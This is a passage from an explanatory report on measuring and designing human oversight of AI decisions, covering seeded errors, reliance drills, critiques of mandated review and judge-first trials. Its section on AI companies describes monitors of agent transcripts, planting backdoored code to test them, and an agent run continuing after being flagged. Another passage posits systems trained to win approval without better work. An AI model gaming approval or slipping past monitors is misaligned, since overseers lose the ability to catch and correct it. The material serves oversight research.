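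The office can also use provisional answers to check whether combining caseworkers with AI is worthwhile. The caseworkers' first answers are right in 89% of cases, the AI's in 95% and the final decisions in 97%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends comparing results with what the human or the AI would achieve alone, and with the best possible use of the information that both provide. The final decisions are right two percentage points more often than the AI's answers. Choosing between the caseworker's answer and the AI's could raise this to at most 99%, because in ten cases neither was right.

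A good score for an experienced caseworker is harder to define. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants decide in sequence, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but 20 also relied on novices. So an office that adopts these measures will mostly have to compare its results with its own past results.

### Tests against known answers

The most direct metrics are the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and the false override rate, the share of right recommendations that they wrongly reject. In the benefits office:

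**Catch rate = 30 / 50 = 60%**

**False override rate = 10 / 950 = about 1%**

The office needs to track both the catch rate and the false override rate, because a caseworker could catch every error by rejecting every recommendation. Correct recommendations also far outnumber wrong ones, so a small rise in the false override rate can cancel a large gain in the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would correct ten more errors a month. If the extra suspicion also raised the false override rate from about 1% to about 2%, caseworkers would introduce roughly ten new errors, and applicants as a group would be no better off.

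A single overall score can hide what has changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations to the AI's advice raised participants' overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one version of the experiment and 3.8 in another, but did not make participants any better at overriding wrong advice. An organisation that had added explanations to help reviewers catch errors would have seen its overall score rise and might have thought the explanations were working.

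The office could obtain right answers by auditing ordinary cases. A senior caseworker could decide a sample of files again without seeing either the AI's recommendation or her colleague's decision. Suppose she audits all 40 overrides in a month and a tenth of the 960 acceptances. She would confirm 30 of the overrides and, on average, find two missed errors among the 96 accepted files. That implies about 20 missed errors across all acceptances, and hence an estimated catch rate of 30 out of 50, or 60%. But a sample of 96 might easily contain no missed errors, or four, which would change the estimate to 100% or 43%. One month's audit is too small to show whether review is improving, so the office would have to pool several months of results.

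A quicker way to test whether reviewers notice mistakes is to plant known ones, called seeded errors, among real cases. The office knows the right answers in advance and can choose how many errors to plant, so it doesn't have to search through a hundred sound decisions to find two bad ones.

### How airports test screeners

Airports provide the best-studied precedent. In threat image projection, software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. According to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, the software adds a fictional threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener suspects something, she presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was fictional. If it was, it disappears and she examines the real bag again; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system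 records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

The projections are meant to train screeners as well as measure their performance. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Frequent fictional threats give screeners practice and feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

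Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many a screener must see before her hit rate depends more on her skill than on her luck in getting easy images. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 211 images in the first five half-years.

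The test became less informative as scores improved. By the last half-year, most screeners were detecting nearly all the projections, and the number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 had risen to 189. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

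They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projections. The projection scores distinguished stronger from weaker screeners well but overstated how many real threats screeners would find.

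The system did not measure false alarms properly, because screeners also reject bags that contain too much liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. An office reviewing AI advice should avoid the same gap. To measure false alarms, an airport would need to include complete images of harmless bags among the tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed a similar laboratory study, which would compare real and fictional threats by hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

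The precedent also differs from AI review in that the X-ray machines in the study had no automatic detection of explosives, so the screeners received no computer advice that a bag was safe. The study is good evidence that seeding can measure how well people detect things, but it does not show that seeding can measure how well they resist a confident wrong recommendation.

### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) adapt the idea to AI advice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse and checks whether the user follows it. They model the drill on phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails.

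An organisation first has to choose errors that are serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anybody would notice them. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone, so the errors must also be in cases that reviewers would get right without the AI. The benefits office could check this by giving caseworkers similar files with no recommendation. A suitable error might be a refusal that cites an old income figure when the new payslip is in the file.

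A language model can generate the errors. Hunter and colleagues asked GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model, which heart condition causes a particular sound through a stethoscope. The model normally gave the correct answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. When they secretly instructed it to mislead the user, it named a narrowed valve instead and added a plausible explanation. Generating errors this way takes little effort, but someone still has to check that each one is neither trivial nor undetectable.

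For doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients, Hunter and colleagues suggest running drills with about one altered email in every thousand, a much lower rate than the airport's 1% to 4%. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would get one drill every 20 working days, and would need 2,000 working days to reach the 100 tests that gave modest reliability at the airport. At that rate, a hospital could learn something about a large department but almost nothing about an individual doctor.

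If the benefits office seeded 20 errors a month among its 1,000 cases and caseworkers caught 12, the measured catch rate would be 60%. But with so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 78%. After five months, the office would have 100 results for the whole team. If five caseworkers shared the work equally, it would need more than two years to collect 100 results for each.

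The organisation must also stop a seeded error before it harms anyone. Hunter and colleagues suggest that the email system could block sending during a drill, and that doctors could suspend drills when a message is urgent. The benefits office could hold the letter until it had removed the error and a caseworker had reviewed the genuine recommendation. It might use altered copies of closed files to avoid delaying a real payment. Even these precautions are inadequate for some work. Hunter and colleagues would run drills for nuclear command and control only in a separate training environment, even though people may behave differently there.

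Hunter and colleagues recommend telling a reviewer at once when she misses an error, and reserving training courses for reviewers who keep missing them. If many reviewers fail, Hunter and colleagues would look for a fault in the system instead. The organisation could then restructure the decision, add further checks or, in an extreme case, remove the AI.

Hunter and colleagues discuss several ways drills could backfire. Employees who might be tricked at any moment may become anxious or resentful. They may grow so suspicious that they reject good advice, which is close to Bainbridge's old warning about artificial computer failures. Or they may switch to unmonitored AI tools on the internet. Hunter and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor morale and debrief people after every drill. The debriefs should explain that AI can also spot things a doctor would miss and that outside tools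 may be unreliable or insecure.

These replies propose sensible procedures but give no evidence that they work. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial that would provide some, in which about 150 medical students would each answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two unscored drill questions with deliberately wrong answers, followed by feedback. If the third group got fewer questions wrong because of bad advice than the second, the drills would have reduced over-reliance. If it did worse overall, the drills would probably have made the students too suspicious of the advice.

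### Recommendations for public bodies and AI companies

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, now recommends most of these methods together. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* of May 2026 is a self-assessment tool for those institutions. It includes performance indicators such as the error detection rate and the override frequency, with regular reports to management. Institutions should also:

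- record how often reviewers agree with one another;
- measure reviewers' average reaction time;
- periodically test how they decide without the system;
- introduce artificial anomalies and record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond;
- audit a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes.

The EDPS would use artificial anomalies only where they neither harm reviewers' performance nor affect the people whose cases are under review. It also wants failures to lead to a search for root causes rather than for someone to blame. The EDPS concludes that a system is deficient and should not be in use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. A high override rate may therefore be a reason to withdraw the software, even if its reviewers are diligent. But the EDPS did not design its checklist as a formal test of compliance,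 and the checklist sets no minimum catch rate. An institution could truthfully tick the box for measuring error detection while its reviewers detected very few errors.

AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale, because AI agents now do much of their research and programming. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., November 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that these companies test their human reviewers with seeded flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor. The companies would plant the flaws throughout the agents' work and measure the share that gets past both the monitors and the people.

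Testing the whole chain matters because reviewers can catch only the flaws that reach them. Suppose the monitors flag 90 of 100 planted flaws and pass them all to reviewers, who recognise 60% of them. The company then catches 54 of the 100. If the monitors passed on only half of the flaws they flagged, the company would catch 27.

For decisions that people still make, such as whether to release a model, Pistillo and colleagues suggest submitting deliberately flawed proposals and reporting how many the responsible people override. They also want companies to report how long it takes to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. This would count as a success in a catch rate, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

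US regulators already require comparable tests in other fields, such as clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Apollo Research has tested the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They expect such tests to overstate how often reviewers catch real failures, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

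Ghanem identifies the conditions a reviewer needs to contribute an independent judgement and chooses an indicator for each, combining several kinds of metric. The table below gives these conditions and indicators in simplified form, and its last column adds responses that the benefits office might consider.

| Condition | Indicator | Possible response to a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | Catch rate on seeded errors without the AI's help | Training and regular unaided practice |
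| **Time** | Median review time against time available; length of the queue | More staff or fewer files |
| **Information** | Missing fields in decision records | Put the evidence and the AI's uncertainty on the screen |
| **Judgement before verdict** | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded before the AI's; rate of disagreement | Hide the recommendation until the caseworker has answered |
| **Vigilance** | Catch rate on seeded errors over time; override rate against the AI's error rate | Shorter sessions, more varied cases |
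| **Organisational independence** | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | Move reviewers out of the team that runs the AI |
| **Power to halt** | Time taken to stop the system in an exercise | Simplify the procedure and rehearse it |

The table helps a manager distinguish problems that would look the same in a single score. If caseworkers miss seeded errors even without the AI, they need training. If they catch the errors on their own but miss them when the AI recommends the wrong answer, they are deferring to it. Ghanem's paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, so it does not show that an office with seven good readings makes better decisions.

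Ghanem also offers a way to check the seeded errors, which is to divide reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If caseworkers miss 25% of the seeded errors, but an audit finds that they miss 40% of the AI's real ones, the ratio is 40/25, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean that they found both kinds equally hard to catch. A ratio of 1.6 means that they are more likely to miss the AI's own errors, so the office should seed errors that resemble those more closely. It should also keep the set of seeded errors secret and change it regularly, because once people learn to recognise the test, it no longer measures how they review ordinary files.

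## The case that these safeguards give false assurance

If an office finds that its caseworkers miss half the AI's errors, people who favour measurement will look for ways to help the caseworkers catch more, but critics of required review doubt that this will help enough. They also think the promise of review persuades officials to adopt systems they should have rejected and gives them somebody else to blame when the systems fail.

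### Green's survey of government policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were policy guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial American uses of risk scores, one in criminal justice and one in child welfare. Green sorted the documents by what they ask of the human:

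| Type of policy | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means** | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| **Emphasise human discretion** | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision when the impact is high |
| **Require "meaningful" human input** | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition |

Green thinks the first type protects very few people. In criminal justice and child welfare, a human usually makes the final decision, so a ban on solely automated decisions doesn't cover the most disputed tools. Read literally, such a law also lets an agency avoid the restriction by having somebody click "confirm". Many of these laws give people a right to human review afterwards, but a claimant has to know about that right and can use it only after the wrong decision has hurt her.

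Policies of the second type assume that people will use their discretion well, but Green cites evidence that they often don't. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants before trial despite recommendations to release them. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

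The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the evidence about police. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so a high rate of detention doesn't prove that any particular override was wrong. The difference in how judges treated Black and white defendants with equal scores is more troubling, because it suggests that discretion can add bias as well as remove it.

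For the third type, Green identifies three requirements for "meaningful" review. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. He objects that most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already disagree, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. He also complained that none of the policies defined "meaningful". This is now partly out of date, because California has adopted a definition and the ICO has drafted five criteria. But both regulators rely on much the same requirements, so Green's doubts about whether those requirements work still apply.

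### How review can protect a bad system

Green's second claim is that human review not only fails to catch errors but also makes flawed tools look acceptable. When critics object that an algorithm is inaccurate or ignores something important, officials can answer that a person will override it when necessary. The objection then loses its force, even though nobody has fixed the algorithm. Green advises improving a tool that needs many overrides, or abandoning it if it can't be improved.

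Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. He argues that there is no reason to use the score if it may never change a decision, and that it has to change some decisions to improve them. This dilemma is slightly too simple, because several plans for supervising an offender might each be defensible on other grounds, and a score could reasonably decide between them. Still, a judge would find it hard to know whether the score had only decided between those plans or had shaped her whole view of the offender.

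Human review also lets an agency describe its system in two incompatible ways. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for assessing job seekers. When people raised concerns, the service called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, with the chief complaining of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a tool into use. A department could perhaps justify using a system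 with that error rate to generate leads, but only if it had good reason to believe that detectives would check every lead.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure she had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

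One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and pilots used to monitoring a highly automated plane suddenly had to fly it themselves. One of them raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. The stall warning then misled them, because it stopped at extreme angles, when the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. One mentioned further down that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

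The person nearest an accident doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign of a malfunction apart from patients' reports of pain, and that inquiries had gone on for months before the accidents became public. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

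A benefits caseworker is in a worse position than those technicians. The payslip that contradicted the AI was in the file, and the log shows that she clicked "confirm" but probably not that her manager had allowed her two minutes per case. The record the office keeps to prove that a human was involved can also make her the obvious person to blame.

### Whom the courts hold responsible

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and does not address legal liability. Courts have more time than journalists and can examine who controlled what, so their rulings are a useful test of whether organisations really escape responsibility.

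A link to the correct policy did not protect Air Canada from liability for its chatbot's wrong advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The policy it linked to excluded applications after the journey. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission" and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

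The Air Canada ruling suggests that an organisation can't easily shift the blame to its software or to the person who relied on it. But no Air Canada employee reviewed the chatbot's answers, so there was no reviewer to blame. The tribunal also didn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but never supplied the relevant part.

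Courts hold the nearest person responsible when lawyers file citations that an AI has invented. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases around May 2025. The company Vaquill reported that Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. These figures are counts of cases, which differ from the number of lawyers whom courts have punished.

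AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a typical modest penalty. A judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, writing that ignorance of the risks of AI "is no longer an excuse", but still granted part of his motion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one American state has amended its court rules to make filers verify that the authorities they cite exist. It also cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. A lawyer might therefore be penalised for an error made by a product sold for legal research.

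These penalties fit the critics' prediction about who will take the blame, but they are weak evidence that the blame is unfair. A lawyer usually chooses to use the tool, signs the filing, and can check whether a cited case exists. Elish's concept applies to people with little control, so it would better fit a junior lawyer whose firm required her to use the tool and gave her no time to check its citations.

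The third ruling, in the SCHUFA case, held the supplier of a score responsible. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the court papers as OQ. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. SCHUFA also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

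The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the judges treated the score itself as the decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, they reasoned, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court saw a risk that companies would circumvent the law in this way.

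This supports the critics' suspicion that a later human decision can hide the fact that a system effectively decides. It also shows that judges can recognise when this happens, although the judgment came more than five years after OQ first complained to the regulator in October 2018. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) emphasises that the result depends on the German court's finding about how strongly lenders relied on the score. The answer might be different for a bank whose staff regularly departed from the scores.

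None of the three rulings concerned an employee assigned to review an AI's output, the position that worries Green most. Such an employee may never appear in court; in Detroit, the officers' own department disciplined them.

### Overseers who lose the skill to oversee

Newer AI systems may make the reviewer's job even harder. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps for a user, such as editing files or making payments. The user wants the task done but also has to judge whether each step is safe. The agent's plans, tool calls and explanations appear faster than she can read them, and after many requests for permission she may stop paying attention to what she approves.

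According to Mitchell and colleagues, the reviewer also gradually loses the skill to judge the work, as Bainbridge's operators did, and a beginner may never acquire it. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a further danger, which Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce more such plans, which would make careful review even less likely. The systems would get better at winning approval without necessarily doing better work. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

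The evidence for lost skills is also less direct than the slogan suggests. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, including a study of brain activity during essay writing, and some consists of users' own accounts. This evidence doesn't show that every kind of oversight erodes people's skills. The airport screeners who practised on fictional threats got better at finding them, though perhaps partly because they learned to recognise the images.

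Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives the user a page to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already running, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They also argue that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances needed for better-aligned systems to make oversight unnecessary.

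Unlike Green, Mitchell and colleagues concentrate on making the human role workable. They want developers to build support into the agents and the organisations that deploy them to change how people work:

| Support | Mainly from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic friction** | Developers | Ask for the user's own view first; demand explicit verification before a consequential step |
| **Decision design** | Developers | Limit what the agent may do without approval; group related actions into one review; let software check whatever needs no judgement |
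| **Behavioural monitoring** | Developers | Watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same; plant known errors |
| **Training and exercises** | Deployers | Have people regularly do the task without AI; teach them to notice their own fatigue |
| **Workload and scheduling** | Deployers | Enforce breaks; rotate people between tasks; share long jobs between shifts |
| **Role design** | Deployers | Choose reviewers who know the subject and don't benefit from approval; remove output targets |

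Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining these supports because some, such as breaks and audits, work even after the reviewer's judgement has deteriorated. But they offer the list as a starting point for research and have not tested the combination.

### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative is to make agencies defend their choice of system before anyone has to review its output. He calls this institutional oversight. In the first stage, the agency writes a report that justifies both the algorithm and the role it proposes for people. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool was, and Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust:

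| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

An algorithm deserves trust if it has been rigorously tested for accuracy and fairness, and if its code, data and development are open. The standard should be higher when the stakes are higher. COMPAS would do badly on openness because its method is secret. In the benefits office, checking whether an income is below €2,000 requires little discretion, so a well-tested system could do most of that work. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment requires more discretion.

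If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find problems, followed by laboratory tests with the professionals who will use the tool. The agency would adopt the tool only if these went well, and would then keep monitoring how staff respond to it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas most of the policies he surveyed required it only to promise that a human would be involved.

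In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how its final version takes them into account.

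### The case for keeping imperfect review

Reviewers don't have to be very good to be useful. The reviewers in the benefits office introduce ten errors a month, so they would do more good than harm even if they corrected only 11 of the AI's errors instead of 30. Green himself cites an evaluation of the child welfare tool in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He doesn't want agencies to let algorithms run without human oversight, and he says how much that oversight could improve is an open question.

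This defence gets weaker as the AI improves. Suppose a new version makes only ten errors in 1,000 cases. If the caseworkers still catch 60% of errors and wrongly reverse about 1% of sound recommendations, they will correct six errors and introduce about ten. The office would then send out about 14 wrong decisions, compared with ten without review. A claimant might still value having a person to answer for the decision, but she couldn't count on review to make it more accurate.

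Green's second claim is that the promise of review leads agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected, so the reviewed system should be compared with staff working without AI. In the invented office, caseworkers' first answers were wrong in 110 of 1,000 cases, so the reviewed system is a large improvement even though reviewers miss many errors. A police department whose facial recognition is usually wrong might well be better off without it. An agency that has never measured how its staff perform alone can't tell which situation it is in.

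Institutional approval also depends on fallible people. The agency that wants the system writes the report about it, perhaps with figures from the vendor, and councillors may understand those figures no better than a caseworker understands a risk score. Volunteers in a short experiment may not behave like staff with a long queue. A majority may also approve a harsh fraud detection system if they expect it to harm only benefit claimants. Green acknowledges that effective public participation is still an open challenge. "The council approved it" could also become as convenient an excuse as "a human reviewed it". Green's procedure would at least record who chose the system and on what evidence, making it harder to put all the blame on the caseworker.

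An agency can use both kinds of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat human oversight as one part of a larger risk-management system and divide that oversight into layers. In the benefits office, a caseworker would correct the cleaner's income, an analyst would notice that outdated tax records were causing similar errors in other files, and a compliance officer could order a correction to the system. But Gaube and colleagues share the critics' concern that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so. An analyst whose warnings nobody has to answer would lack that power, much like a caseworker with two minutes per file.

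## The case for fewer and better designed reviews

A caseworker with two minutes per file will miss errors however conscientious she is. Advocates of redesigning review therefore blame the job more than the reviewer, who has to sign off on every case, usually in a hurry and after seeing the AI's recommendation. They would change when and how people see the advice, reserve people's attention for the cases that need it, and let the AI or a person decide alone where that works best.

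### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Seeing an AI's suggestion can sway even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

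One remedy is cognitive forcing, a design that makes a person think before accepting advice. Doctors used it before they had AI, in the form of checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI gave suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of how confident it was. Others used one of three forcing designs:

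- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** the participant answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change her answer.
- **Wait:** the participant waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

Buçinca and colleagues first analysed the forcing designs as a group, and then found no significant differences among the three. These are the results for the choice of which ingredient to remove:

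| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Chose correctly when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Chose correctly over all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but left much of it in place. When the AI was wrong, people who had not seen its suggestion did far better than people in the forcing designs. Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals. Since it helped with the quarter of meals the AI got wrong, participants must have done slightly worse on the rest, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, the fall in over-reliance from 30% to 26% could easily have been chance.

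Participants found the forcing designs more complex and liked and trusted them a little less, although the differences in liking and trust could have been due to chance. Across the experiment, the people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A manager who chose the design that staff preferred might well pick the one that protects them least.

The benefits were also unequal. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people with a low need for cognition, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. The two groups gained about equally on the easier question of which ingredient to remove, so the inequality appeared mainly when the task got harder.

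### AI that chooses how to help

If people respond differently to the same design, software could choose a design for each person and case. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a system, described in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The work has since appeared in a journal, and Harvard's engineering school presented it in 2026 as a way to combat over-reliance.

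Participants chose between two sets of exercises for fictional people with different goals and medical conditions. The system could show a recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer help on request, or give no help. It learned from the decisions of 142 earlier participants, who had received these kinds of help more or less at random. It estimated which kind of help led to the best results for each combination of circumstances, such as how much the person already knew and how much they enjoyed thinking.

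In two experiments with 316 and 964 participants, some people received help that the system chose to make their decisions more accurate. They did better than people who always received a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, participants high in need for cognition got 75% of decisions right with this help, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone. Assisted people rarely beat both, because people with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone.

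However, Buçinca and colleagues told the system whether the AI's answer was right in each case, a simplification they call "not realistic". The system learned to withhold help mostly when the AI was wrong and to show the recommendation when it was right. In a real office, it would have to infer whether the answer was right from the AI's confidence, so it would sometimes hide good advice or show wrong advice in which the AI had high confidence. The experiments therefore show how much people could gain from seeing advice selectively, but not how much of that gain an organisation could achieve.

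The system was less successful at helping people learn. When Buçinca and colleagues trained it to improve participants' later unaided decisions, it beat the version trained for accuracy only in the first experiment, and only among people low in need for cognition. These people also rarely asked for help when it was available on request, so an office that hid every recommendation behind a button might leave some caseworkers without good advice.

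### The heart-sound trial

A randomised trial published in November 2026 tested the judge-first design. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 doctors still training in a specialty and 11 experienced doctors.

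Participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Each then classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The AI gave the right answer for 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. The researchers didn't tell participants about the decline. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong.

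Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer, rated their confidence and then saw the recommendation. They could replay the recording and change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected the second group to be better at overriding wrong advice.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the fourth and last. In that last block, participants who judged first got 52% right, and those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The gap is little more than one recording in ten, and over all 40 recordings the groups did about equally well. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it does harm. The last block was also an extreme case, because the AI was always wrong and the pictures didn't match the sounds. The researchers can't tell which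 of the two mainly produced the result.

The judge-first group's first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the participants had not become worse at hearing murmurs. Once the AI became unreliable, they abandoned enough correct answers that their final accuracy fell below their unaided accuracy. Their confidence in their own first answers also declined, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made people doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed one.

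In the first block, when the AI worked well, participants did worse than the AI alone. Schlicker and colleagues therefore ask organisations to define successful oversight. A hospital might want doctors with AI to outperform the AI, or only to do no worse than doctors without it. Participants did not meet the second standard when the AI was unreliable.

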